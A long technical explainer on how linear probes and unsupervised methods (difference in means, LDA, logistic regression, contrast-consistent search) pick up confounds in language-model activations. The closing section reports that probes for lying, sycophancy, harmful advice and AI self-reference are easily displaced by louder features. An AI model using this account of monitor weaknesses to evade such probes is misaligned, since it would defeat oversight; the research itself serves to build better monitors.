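Suppose a feature takes the value +s or −s, and its sign agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples in each class. The gap between its class means is then 2s(2p − 1). A distractor agrees with the label half the time, so its gap is zero. If language has s = 3 and agrees with the label in 90% of passages, its gap is 4.8. A code feature with s = 1 that always matches the label has a gap of only 2.

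The difference in means doesn't depend on a feature's variance, so it stays the same when a balanced distractor becomes ten times larger. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method with logistic regression, which learns from every training activation and not only from the two class means.

The formula also explains some choices in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built for their truth probes. One dataset contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", with one true and one false statement for each city, so the gap is exactly zero for whatever the network represents about the city itself. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so that statements ending in "China", for example, would not be mostly false or mostly true.

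These precautions leave another feature, text probability, correlated with truth. The log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gives to these statements has a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but −0.63 when the statements contain "not". If text probability has a similar spread in both sets, pooling them shrinks the difference in its mean between true and false statements to about an eighth of its size in the first set, while the difference for truth stays the same. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both sets generalised better, mainly because they did better on other negated statements.

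### A distractor at an angle to the concept

Marks and Tegmark's argument for difference in means concerns a distractor, not a confound. They suppose that a network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and that the two directions are not at right angles. This may be common, since a network that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles.

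For example, suppose truth shifts the activation by ±1 along (1, 0), the distractor shifts it by ±3 along (0.6, 0.8), and all four combinations are equally common.

| Statement | Distractor | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| True | −3 | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| False | +3 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| False | −3 | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

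The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so difference in means recovers the truth direction exactly. With a threshold at zero, the resulting probe still misclassifies two of the four combinations, because the distractor shifts the activation by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 along the truth direction, while truth shifts it by only 1. If the distractor's strength were below 1.67, the same probe would classify all four combinations correctly.

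Because the classes here are separable, logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction, (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the distractor. It classifies all four combinations correctly, although it points about 37 degrees away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, which it is for finding the truth direction, but it helps in classifying these statements.

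The tilt can reduce accuracy on new data. Suppose the distractor is constant there, but another feature shifts the activation by ±3 along (0, 1). Difference in means gives the new feature no weight and classifies every statement correctly. The tilted probe gives it a weight of −0.6, so the feature moves a truth score of ±0.8 up or down by 1.8, and the probe gets half the combinations wrong. Logistic regression cancels the features that varied in its training data, which may make it sensitive to others.

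Marks and Tegmark therefore use two probes based on the mean difference θ = μ₊ − μ₋, which they call mass-mean probes:

p(h) = σ(θ · h) for new kinds of data

p(h) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h) for held-out data from the same source as the training data

Here σ is the logistic function and Σ is the within-class covariance. The activations are centred, so no threshold is needed. Across the test sets, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, but less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

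### Linear discriminant analysis

The second of these formulas is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that Fisher introduced in 1936:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the coordinates vary independently within each class, LDA divides each coordinate's mean gap by its within-class variance. When they vary together, the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix also corrects for that. If we add noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction to the four combinations above, LDA gives a direction of (0.81, −0.58), very close to the max-margin one.

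LDA and logistic regression agree exactly in an important special case. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the log-odds that h belongs to the positive class are

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The terms quadratic in h are the same for both classes, so they cancel. Logistic regression fits log-odds that are linear in h, so with unlimited data it converges to the LDA direction. Marks and Tegmark prove the result by changing coordinates so that the within-class variance is the same in every direction. In those coordinates the mean difference is the best direction, and changing back gives the LDA direction.

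*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds that, under these assumptions, no other score separates the classes with a higher AUROC.

### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues explain why one direction can be best for describing a feature and another for detecting it. A forward model describes how the signal produces the measurements:

x = a s + ε

The vector a is the signal's pattern, which gives its strength in each measurement channel. A backward model estimates the signal from the measurements as ŝ = w · x, where w is the filter. The filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and this suppression can make w very different from a.

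In one of their examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel carries information about the class. Within each class, the first channel has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The LDA filter is proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. Noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding the second channel cancels some of the noise in the first. The filter's output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

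They also prove that every linear filter has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single filter, it is

a ∝ Σₓ w

where Σₓ is the covariance of the measurements. This is the covariance between each channel and the filter's output. In the example, using the within-class covariance gives the same direction, with components of 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0. The pattern therefore points along the first channel, as it should. For two classes, as *Navigating Neural Space* shows, the pattern for the label is simply the difference between the class means.

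This distinction matters for anyone who adds a probe direction to a model's activations. In the truth example, adding the filter (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 units of truth and subtracts 0.75 units of the distractor. Marks and Tegmark's interventions usually changed the model's answers more with the difference in means than with the logistic direction.

Patterns and filters also point in very different directions in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The pattern had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference in means, but 0.30 with the probe's weights for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

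The probe weights also changed more with the training data than the difference in means did. Each probe had five versions, each trained with a different fifth of the data held out. The two least similar versions had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. The difference in means can still be confounded despite this stability, because a confound present throughout the data contributes the same gap to every version.

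*Navigating Neural Space* compares both kinds of direction in image networks against a known true direction. The researchers added artificial concepts, such as timestamps on skin photographs, and measured each concept's true direction using pairs of images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a max-margin classifier, although the support vector machine separated the classes better. One dataset consisted of synthetic birds whose other body parts varied at random, so those parts were distractors that averaging should remove.

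Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern is only as good as the filter or label used to compute it. If a probe's score tracks a mixture of code and Spanish, its pattern is the pattern of that mixture.

### A confound that agrees 90% of the time

Suppose code shifts the activation by ±1 along one direction, with noise of variance 0.25, and language shifts it by ±3 along a perpendicular direction, without noise. The two classes are equally common, and language agrees with the label in 90% of passages. A probe that used only the code direction would classify 97.7% of passages correctly.

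The mean gaps are 2 for code and 4.8 for language, so difference in means gives weights of (2, 4.8). Typical English code at (1, −3) scores 2 − 14.4 = −12.4, so the probe classifies it as prose. The probe is in effect a language detector, with 90% accuracy on data like its training set.

LDA divides each gap by the within-class variance. For code the variance is 0.25, so the weight is 2/0.25 = 8. For language the variance is 9 − 2.4² = 3.24, because a tenth of each class has the unusual language, so the weight is 4.8/3.24 ≈ 1.5. Typical English code now scores about 3.6, so the probe classifies it correctly. Logistic regression does better still, converging to the true log-odds, which are 8 times the code coordinate plus or minus the same 2.2 for language as in the previous section.

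| Method | Weights (code, language) | Accuracy on conflict examples | Agreement above which typical conflict examples are misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 4.8) | 0% | 56% |
| LDA | (8, 1.5) | 81% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | (8, 0.7) | 93% | 99.97% |

The last column follows from how much language contributes to each method's score. In difference in means, a feature's scale counts twice, once in the weight and once in the activation that the weight multiplies. A confound with shift b therefore outweighs a concept with shift a when b²(2p − 1) > a². If the confound's shift is three times the concept's, it only needs to agree with the label 56% of the time. In LDA and logistic regression, language's contribution depends only on how often it agrees with the label, not on its scale.

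The same calculation shows that the usual advice is right when the confound is faint. If language shifted the activation by only 0.1, it would contribute less than 1% as much as code to the difference-in-means score. It would still contribute about 27% as much to the logistic regression score, as long as the probe could read it without noise. Logistic regression is more resistant than difference in means when the confound is prominent.

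LDA and logistic regression differ here because language takes only two values, so the classes are not Gaussian. LDA gives language more weight when its variance within each class is smaller, and this variance shrinks as agreement rises. Above about 99.3% agreement, LDA relies on language even more than difference in means does. Noise in the language coordinate would limit this effect.

The logistic result assumes plenty of data. With too little, a logistic probe can memorise its conflict examples, as it did in Puli and colleagues' simulation. Difference in means would do no better on that data. It would put a weight of about 2 on the concept and 16 on the confound, whose shift is ten times as large, so a typical new conflict example would score about 2 − 160 = −158.

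Converting the LDA filter into a pattern does not remove the confound, because LDA's pattern is always proportional to the mean difference. The pattern here is (2, 4.8) again. Someone who used difference in means to isolate a direction for code would get one that mostly represents language.

### A confound that always agrees

When the training data contain only Spanish code and English prose, the two mean gaps are 2 and 6. If both coordinates have noise of variance 0.25, difference in means gives (2, 6) and LDA gives (8, 24), which points in the same direction. Logistic regression also converges to this direction, and all three methods classify English code as prose.

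The outcome would change if the language feature were much noisier than the code feature. With a noise variance of 9 along the language direction, LDA would give weights of about (8, 0.67), and typical English code would score 6. But that would be luck, because the data don't show which of the two features the team meant.

A team that wanted to detect Spanish would train on the same passages with the same labels, so it would get the same probe for any given choice of loss, penalty and covariance estimate. Distinguishing Spanish from the intended concept requires examples where the two conflict, or some other source of knowledge about the features.

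### Chance imbalance

A feature that is independent of the label in general may still be correlated with it in a particular training set. Suppose a distractor shifts the activation by ±3 at random, and there are 50 examples in each class. The mean of the distractor in each class varies with a standard deviation of 3/√50 ≈ 0.42, so the gap between the classes has a standard deviation of

3 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.6

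This is close to a third of the gap of 2 from a concept with a shift of ±1. If the distractor is at right angles to the concept, a gap of 0.6 tilts the difference in means by about 17 degrees. A probe with weights (2, 0.6) gives an example of the concept a score of only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 when the distractor points the other way. In about 27% of training sets of this size, the distractor's gap exceeds 0.67, and the probe then misclassifies the half of new passages in which the distractor points against the concept.

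Four times as many examples would halve the typical gap. LDA mostly removes the problem without more data because it divides the gap by the distractor's variance of 9. This gives the distractor a weight of about 0.07, compared with 8 for a concept with a noise variance of 0.25.

With many distractors, some will have large gaps by chance. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the largest sample correlation among unrelated variables rises with the number of dimensions. If there were 1,000 independent distractors of this strength, the largest chance gap would typically be about 2, as large as the concept's. In general, the chance part of the mean difference has an expected squared length of

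(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) × total within-class variance

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With 50 examples in each class and a total variance of 100, this is 4, so the chance part is as long as the concept's part.

Researchers can remove some of this imbalance by design. Marks and Tegmark used each city in both a true and a false statement, so the cities could not differ by chance between the true and false sets. This works only for features that the researcher has thought of and can hold fixed.

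### The cost of estimating the covariance

LDA needs the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of 100 examples in two classes has no within-class variation along at least 3,998 directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

With more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but can be unreliable. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for least-squares regression, which gives the same direction as LDA when the labels are +1 and −1. They work with the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions, so the weight on each one depends only on that direction:

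weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the label still has a covariance with the label of about σ/√n by chance, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Without an L2 penalty, the probe's weight on that direction is about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks.

With 100 examples, a trained probe gives a chance weight of about 0.03 to a direction with a standard deviation of 3, and about 3.3 to one with a standard deviation of 0.03. Difference in means has the opposite weakness. It puts most of the unwanted weight on the direction with the larger standard deviation, because the chance gaps between the class means are 0.6 and 0.006, respectively.

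On data like the training set, the quiet direction adds little to the score, because 3.3 × 0.03 is 0.1. If the activations varied along it with a standard deviation of 3 in new data, it would add about 10. Testing on held-out data from the same source cannot detect this risk.

Emneby and colleagues found weights of this kind in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The unpenalised probe predicted its target with a mean squared error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for a penalised probe. The variance of the activations was about 10⁻⁸ along the unpenalised probe's direction and 5.1 along the penalised probe's. Chance could not explain the choice of direction, since the dataset contained every possible sequence up to a length of eight. The low-variance directions had a small but real covariance with the target, but the paper did not identify its source.

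A penalty limits the weight on quiet directions. For two classes, it produces a family of probes between LDA and difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* calls the small-λ end of this family the probe end and the large-λ end the mean-difference end. (λ here corresponds to λ/n in Emneby and colleagues.) As λ grows, the probe stops correcting for variance, and prominent confounds regain their influence. In the example with 90% agreement, the probe classifies typical English code correctly only when λ is below about 0.23. When λ is set to the average variance of the two coordinates, about 1.7, the probe misclassifies it.

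The table shows how each method fares in these situations, using the shifts and noise levels from the examples.

| Training data | Difference in means | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced distractor at an angle to the concept | Finds the concept's direction but misclassifies when the distractor's shift along it is larger than the concept's | Classifies correctly, but its weights are not the concept's direction | Same as LDA |
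| Prominent confound, agreement of 90% | Fails on conflict examples | 81% correct on conflict examples | 93% correct with ample data, but can memorise the exceptions in high dimensions |
| Faint confound, agreement of 90% | Almost unaffected | Still relies on it if it is readable | Still relies on it if it is readable |
| Confound that always agrees | Cannot separate it from the concept | Cannot separate it from the concept | Cannot separate it from the concept |
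| Few examples, loud distractor | Picks up a chance gap | Little affected if it can estimate the covariance | Little affected if the classes overlap |
| Fewer examples than dimensions | Still defined, but noisy | Not defined without a penalty | Separates the training data, partly by memorising noise |

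## Theory: why methods without labels find the feature with the largest spread

Difference in means cancels a balanced distractor because the labels determine which activations go into each average. Some methods use no labels, so a distractor can determine the direction they return. Researchers use such methods because human labels may be wrong or unavailable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that human supervision may become less effective as tasks grow more complex. They try to recover what a model represents as true from its activations alone.

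### Contrast pairs and normalisation

The method turns each yes-or-no question qᵢ into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺ᵢ) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻ᵢ). Exactly one version is true, but you can build the pair without knowing which.

The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues normalise the two sets separately, subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation:

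h̃⁺ᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ᵢ = h⁻ᵢ − μ⁻

They also rescale the activations, which they consider less essential.

A simple model shows what this removes. Suppose each question also mentions somebody's guess, as in "Maria's guess is no. Are cats mammals?", and the guesses are right half the time. Let tᵢ be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let dᵢ be +1 or −1 for Maria's guess in the same way. The two activations are

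h⁺ᵢ = m + e + zᵢ + ½(tᵢ u_truth + 3dᵢ u_guess)

h⁻ᵢ = m − e + zᵢ − ½(tᵢ u_truth + 3dᵢ u_guess)

Here e is the effect of the last word, and zᵢ is everything the two versions share, such as the topic. The direction u_truth separates true statements from false ones, and u_guess separates answers that agree with Maria from answers that disagree. Normalisation removes m and e. Subtracting one half of the pair from the other removes zᵢ and leaves the pair difference:

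Δᵢ = tᵢ u_truth + 3dᵢ u_guess

A feature remains after both steps if it changes between the two versions and the direction of the change varies from question to question. Both truth and agreement with Maria meet this condition.

A word that appears in both versions of a question should cancel, because it belongs to zᵢ. It can still matter if the network represents the combination of that word with the answer, since the combination changes between the two versions. Commenters on a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest this is why irrelevant words can influence contrast-pair methods, but their only evidence is a description of some plots. Cluster normalisation, a later variant, groups similar activations and normalises within each group, which would remove the Maria term if the groups matched her guesses.

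Normalisation can also remove part of the truth feature. If the correct answer is "Yes" for 90% of questions, the truth term has a mean of 0.8 in the pair differences. Subtracting that mean leaves values of 0.2 and −1.8 instead of 1 and −1, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.36. A little noise then pushes many "Yes" questions below zero, and weaker distractors can exceed truth in variance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced answers cause such failures, and points out that Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. Balancing a dataset exactly requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid using.

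### Principal components and k-means

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues compute it for the pair differences and classify each question by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction.

In the example, suppose the truth and guess directions are at right angles and all four combinations of tᵢ and dᵢ are equally common. The pair differences then sit at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their variance is 1 along the truth direction and 9 along the guess direction. Along a unit vector with components v₁ and v₂ it is

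v₁² + 9v₂²

The variance is largest along (0, 1), so the first principal component is the guess direction. The resulting probe detects Maria's opinion and predicts the correct answer 50% of the time.

Given the same differences and the correct answers, difference in means returns (2, 0) and the max-margin direction is (1, 0), so neither supervised method picks up the guess. More data shrinks any chance correlation between the guess and the answer, but it only makes the principal component a more precise estimate of the guess direction. If only 10% of the questions mentioned a guess, the guess would contribute a variance of 0.9, less than truth does, and the first principal component would be the truth direction.

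K-means with two clusters divides the pair differences into two groups to minimise the average squared distance between each point and its group's centre. Splitting the four points by Maria's guess puts the centres at (0, 3) and (0, −3) and gives an average squared distance of 1. Splitting them by truth gives 9, so the best split is by the guess. The usual algorithm improves the centres step by step and can get stuck on a worse split. If the two starting centres differ only in truth, it keeps the truth split, but restarting from other centres would find the better one.

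Burns and colleagues saw that variance is a flawed criterion, because a network could represent a feature on a larger scale without behaving differently, as long as its later layers compensated. They therefore also tried a bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the points form two tight groups. It minimises the variance within the two groups divided by the total variance, so the scale of a direction doesn't matter. But the search picks whichever feature separates the points most cleanly, which needn't be truth. If we add noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction to the example, the ratio is about 0.37 for truth and 0.05 for the guess, so the search still picks the guess. It would pick truth if truth were the cleaner signal, for example with a noise variance of 0.01 along the truth direction and 1 along the guess direction.

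None of these methods determines which of its two groups means "Yes". Burns and colleagues score both assignments on the test set and report the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52% on average this way. They also describe a way to tell which group is which without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into is therefore the false one.

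### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a linear probe whose output, p(x) = σ(w · h̃ + b), stands for the probability that statement x is true. Its loss has two terms for each contrast pair:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would make it zero, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

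| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Burns and colleagues train it ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss.

They had two reasons to expect this to find truth. Truth is useful for many tasks, so training a language model can lead it to represent truth internally. Truth also follows logical rules that they thought few other features would follow. For example, a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

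### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Their first theorem concerns an arbitrary rule g that assigns 0 or 1 to every question. The rule might record Maria's guess, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

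p(x⁺ᵢ) = g(qᵢ) and p(x⁻ᵢ) = 1 − g(qᵢ)

The theorem states that this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that its answer to each question is g(qᵢ). The proof substitutes the probe into the loss:

- The consistency term is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = [g − g]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min{g, 1 − g}², which is zero because g is either 0 or 1.
- The averaged prediction is ½[g + 1 − (1 − g)] = g.

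The probe can satisfy the consistency condition with any feature by giving opposite answers to the two halves of each pair. The halves are negations of each other, but nothing in the loss relates one question to another.

The second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities, such as a sigmoid produces. Take any probe p, and let a(q) be the answer it gives to question q, written as 0 or 1. For any rule g, define

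p′(x^±) = p(x^±) ⊕ [a(q) ⊕ g(q)], where u ⊕ v = (1 − u)v + (1 − v)u

The new probe keeps both probabilities when the old probe agrees with g on a question, and replaces each probability p with 1 − p when it disagrees. The new probe gives g's answer to every question, and its loss equals the old probe's. For example, if the old probe disagrees with g and has p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the new probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after.

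The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss, because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. In the example, the original term would change from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which is 0.01 in both cases.

### Which feature training finds

The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions that assign numbers to statements, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them if it could. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the first gap but argue that the burden of proof is not theirs, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. They conclude that whether CCS works is an empirical question about inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others.

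When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a linear probe can usually memorise noise and reach a loss near zero on its training pairs for almost any division of the questions. Most of these divisions would not carry over to new questions. But the CCS probes that Burns and colleagues trained often carried over, sometimes after training on very few pairs and often to entirely different datasets, so training seems to find features that many questions share.

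The example with Maria's guess shows how the choice between two such features can depend on their size. With b fixed at zero and no weight on the shared part zᵢ, the consistency loss is always zero, so only the confidence loss matters. A probe of length one along the truth direction gives scores of ±0.5 and a loss of 0.14. A probe of the same length along the guess direction gives scores of ±1.5 and a loss of 0.03. A truth probe three times as long would also have a loss of 0.03, so neither feature has a lower minimum loss.

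Gradient descent with small steps produces a probe that detects only one of the two features. The weight on whichever feature contributes more to the scores at the start keeps growing, while the weight on the other shrinks towards zero. The probe ends up detecting truth only if the starting weight on truth is more than three times the weight on the guess, which happens in about 20% of random starts. Runs that detect the guess also reduce their loss faster, because their scores grow nine times as fast from the same level. Keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten therefore makes it very likely that the final probe detects the guess.

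The outcome of real CCS training also depends on the random start. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using activations from one layer of Llama-2-7b. On sentiment and simple factual statements, nearly every start gave the same accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

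They also removed each loss term in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The degenerate answer of 0.5 does not fully explain this drop, because accuracy stayed low when they forced the weight vector to have length one and excluded directions in which the data do not vary. Their explanation is that the consistency term is easy to satisfy along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, since all the probabilities are then close to 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with high variance. On IMDB movie reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

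### How much the consistency term adds

Burns and colleagues found that the simpler methods did nearly as well as CCS. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten datasets and five models.

| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | No | 67.2% |
| First principal component | No | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | No | 70.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

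Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the models. Farquhar and colleagues read the same figures as evidence that much of the performance comes from contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and little from the consistency loss. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS and varied less between runs. CCS and principal components also gave the same answer to individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

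The similarity is partly built in. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two halves along some direction, the variance of their difference is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the total when the two halves' scores move in opposite directions, as the consistency loss requires. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) built a loss directly from the midpoints of the pairs and the displacements between their halves. With a suitable setting, this loss produced probe weights very similar to those of CCS.

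But the first principal component can also be a direction in which the two halves vary independently. If each half had a variance of 5 along such a direction, the difference would have a variance of 10, more than the guess in the example. The consistency loss penalises that direction because the probabilities it gives the two halves don't add up to one. This may explain what Schouten and Bloem found when they took activations from the full stop after the answer. For statements about which country a city is in, the first principal component was 51% accurate and the second 97%, while CCS reached 98% or more from every start. The first component also failed on two more of the nine datasets. At the answer token, where the contrast is usually strongest, it matched CCS on most datasets. So the consistency term helps in some cases, but it can't exclude a feature like Maria's guess, which is as consistent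 as truth.

Schouten and Bloem's own method favours directions in which adding the two halves cancels more of the variance, and it returns a ranked list of directions. On COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top direction predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time. The examples with the most extreme scores suggested that this direction separated bad events from good ones, as the two choices often differed in sentiment. The second direction predicted the correct choice 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68%, but identifying it required the dataset's labels.

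Burns has suggested that there may be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict the text they write. The beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be just as consistent under negation as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not necessarily distinguish them from the model's.

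## Experiments in which a planted feature tracks the label

Theory predicts which of two features a probe will detect when both fit the labels equally well. Researchers can test this by training a probe on data in which two features always occur together, then testing it on conflict examples, where only one of the two is present. Because the researchers chose both features, the probe's answers on these examples show which one it relies on. This is harder to determine with an ordinary dataset, because nobody has a full list of the features that correlate with the label.

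### 37 features in 1,326 contests

A study published in August 2026 applied this design to 37 features of text. Some, such as language and formality, run through a whole passage, while others, such as the word "walnut" or a random string of characters, appear once. The list also includes properties that matter for monitoring AI systems: lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's mistaken claim) and a writer's references to itself as an AI.

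Each feature has two values, so a pair of features gives four kinds of passage. The researchers could build all four for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each of these pairs in both orientations (for example, Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and scripts applied mechanical features such as capital letters. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each passage for each of its two features separately. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so topic could not predict the label. The researchers matched passage lengths in the test data but not in the training data. However, length predicted the winning feature only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

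They trained three kinds of classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model:

- a linear probe on the activations averaged over the whole passage
- a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a question that asks the model to sort the passage into category X or Y
- a fine-tuned model, meaning one whose own weights they adjusted until it answered that question correctly on the training data

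For each contest they measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the conflict examples, in log-odds averaged over the two kinds. The unit is the nat, and a margin of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. They then looked for one number per feature, its strength s, such that for any two features A and B

margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work in the same way, with one number per player and an expected result that depends on the difference.

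To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated every strength from the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. They were right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuned models. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 99.7% of cases for probes and 98.4% for fine-tuned models. Each feature in a left-out pair still appeared in about 35 other pairs, so the test shows that a feature is about equally strong against different opponents. It does not show that anyone could predict the strength of a feature outside the list, which would require a measurement made before training.

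### Why the larger shift wins

The mean difference, with the other feature in each pair balanced, is such a measurement. A feature's strength for the averaged probe closely followed the size of this difference, even for unusual features such as the random string and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits.

The type of probe explains much of this agreement. A footnote in the study describes it as logistic regression with a strong penalty on the weights, and such a probe points in nearly the same direction as the difference in means. When the training data contain only Spanish code and English prose, that direction is u_code + u_lang, where each vector is the shift that a feature causes. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, the average English code passage lies at u_code − u_lang, so its score is proportional to

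(u_code + u_lang) · (u_code − u_lang) = ‖u_code‖² − ‖u_lang‖²

The strength of a feature is therefore the squared length of its shift, and the probe follows the feature with the larger shift. The formula also explains why one number per feature is enough to predict which feature the probe follows, and why the results are so consistent across pairs of features. The products of u_code and u_lang cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the two directions overlap.

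Reversing the correlation should make no difference either. Training on English code and Spanish prose gives the direction u_code − u_lang, and Spanish code then gets the same score as English code did before. In the experiments, reversing a pair seldom changed which feature the probe learned, but it sometimes changed what the fine-tuned model learned. After training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model sorted by mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness, it sorted by confidence. They could not explain why reversing some pairs had this effect and reversing others did not.

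The probe experiments confirm that feature effects on real activations add up closely enough for the formula to work across hundreds of pairs. They are weaker evidence about probes trained in other ways. For LDA, a feature's strength becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹u, so a feature with a smaller shift but less noise can be the stronger one, and comparing mean differences alone would then identify the wrong feature.

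For fine-tuned models, the mean difference over the passage was a much weaker guide. Marks that appear once, such as a planted word, were stronger than their small effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The researchers guess that fine-tuned models can attend to a single informative token, but they did not establish this. The mean difference at the last token of the question tracked fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the average over the passage.

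### Safety-relevant features rank near the bottom

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest. If another feature always accompanies the lies in a probe's training data, a probe for lying is therefore likely to learn that feature instead.

Choosing a different layer would help little. Language was strong in the early and late layers but fell sharply in the middle ones, and the opposite was true of whether a passage argues for a position. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every depth, but harmfulness and refusal varied more in the middle layers.

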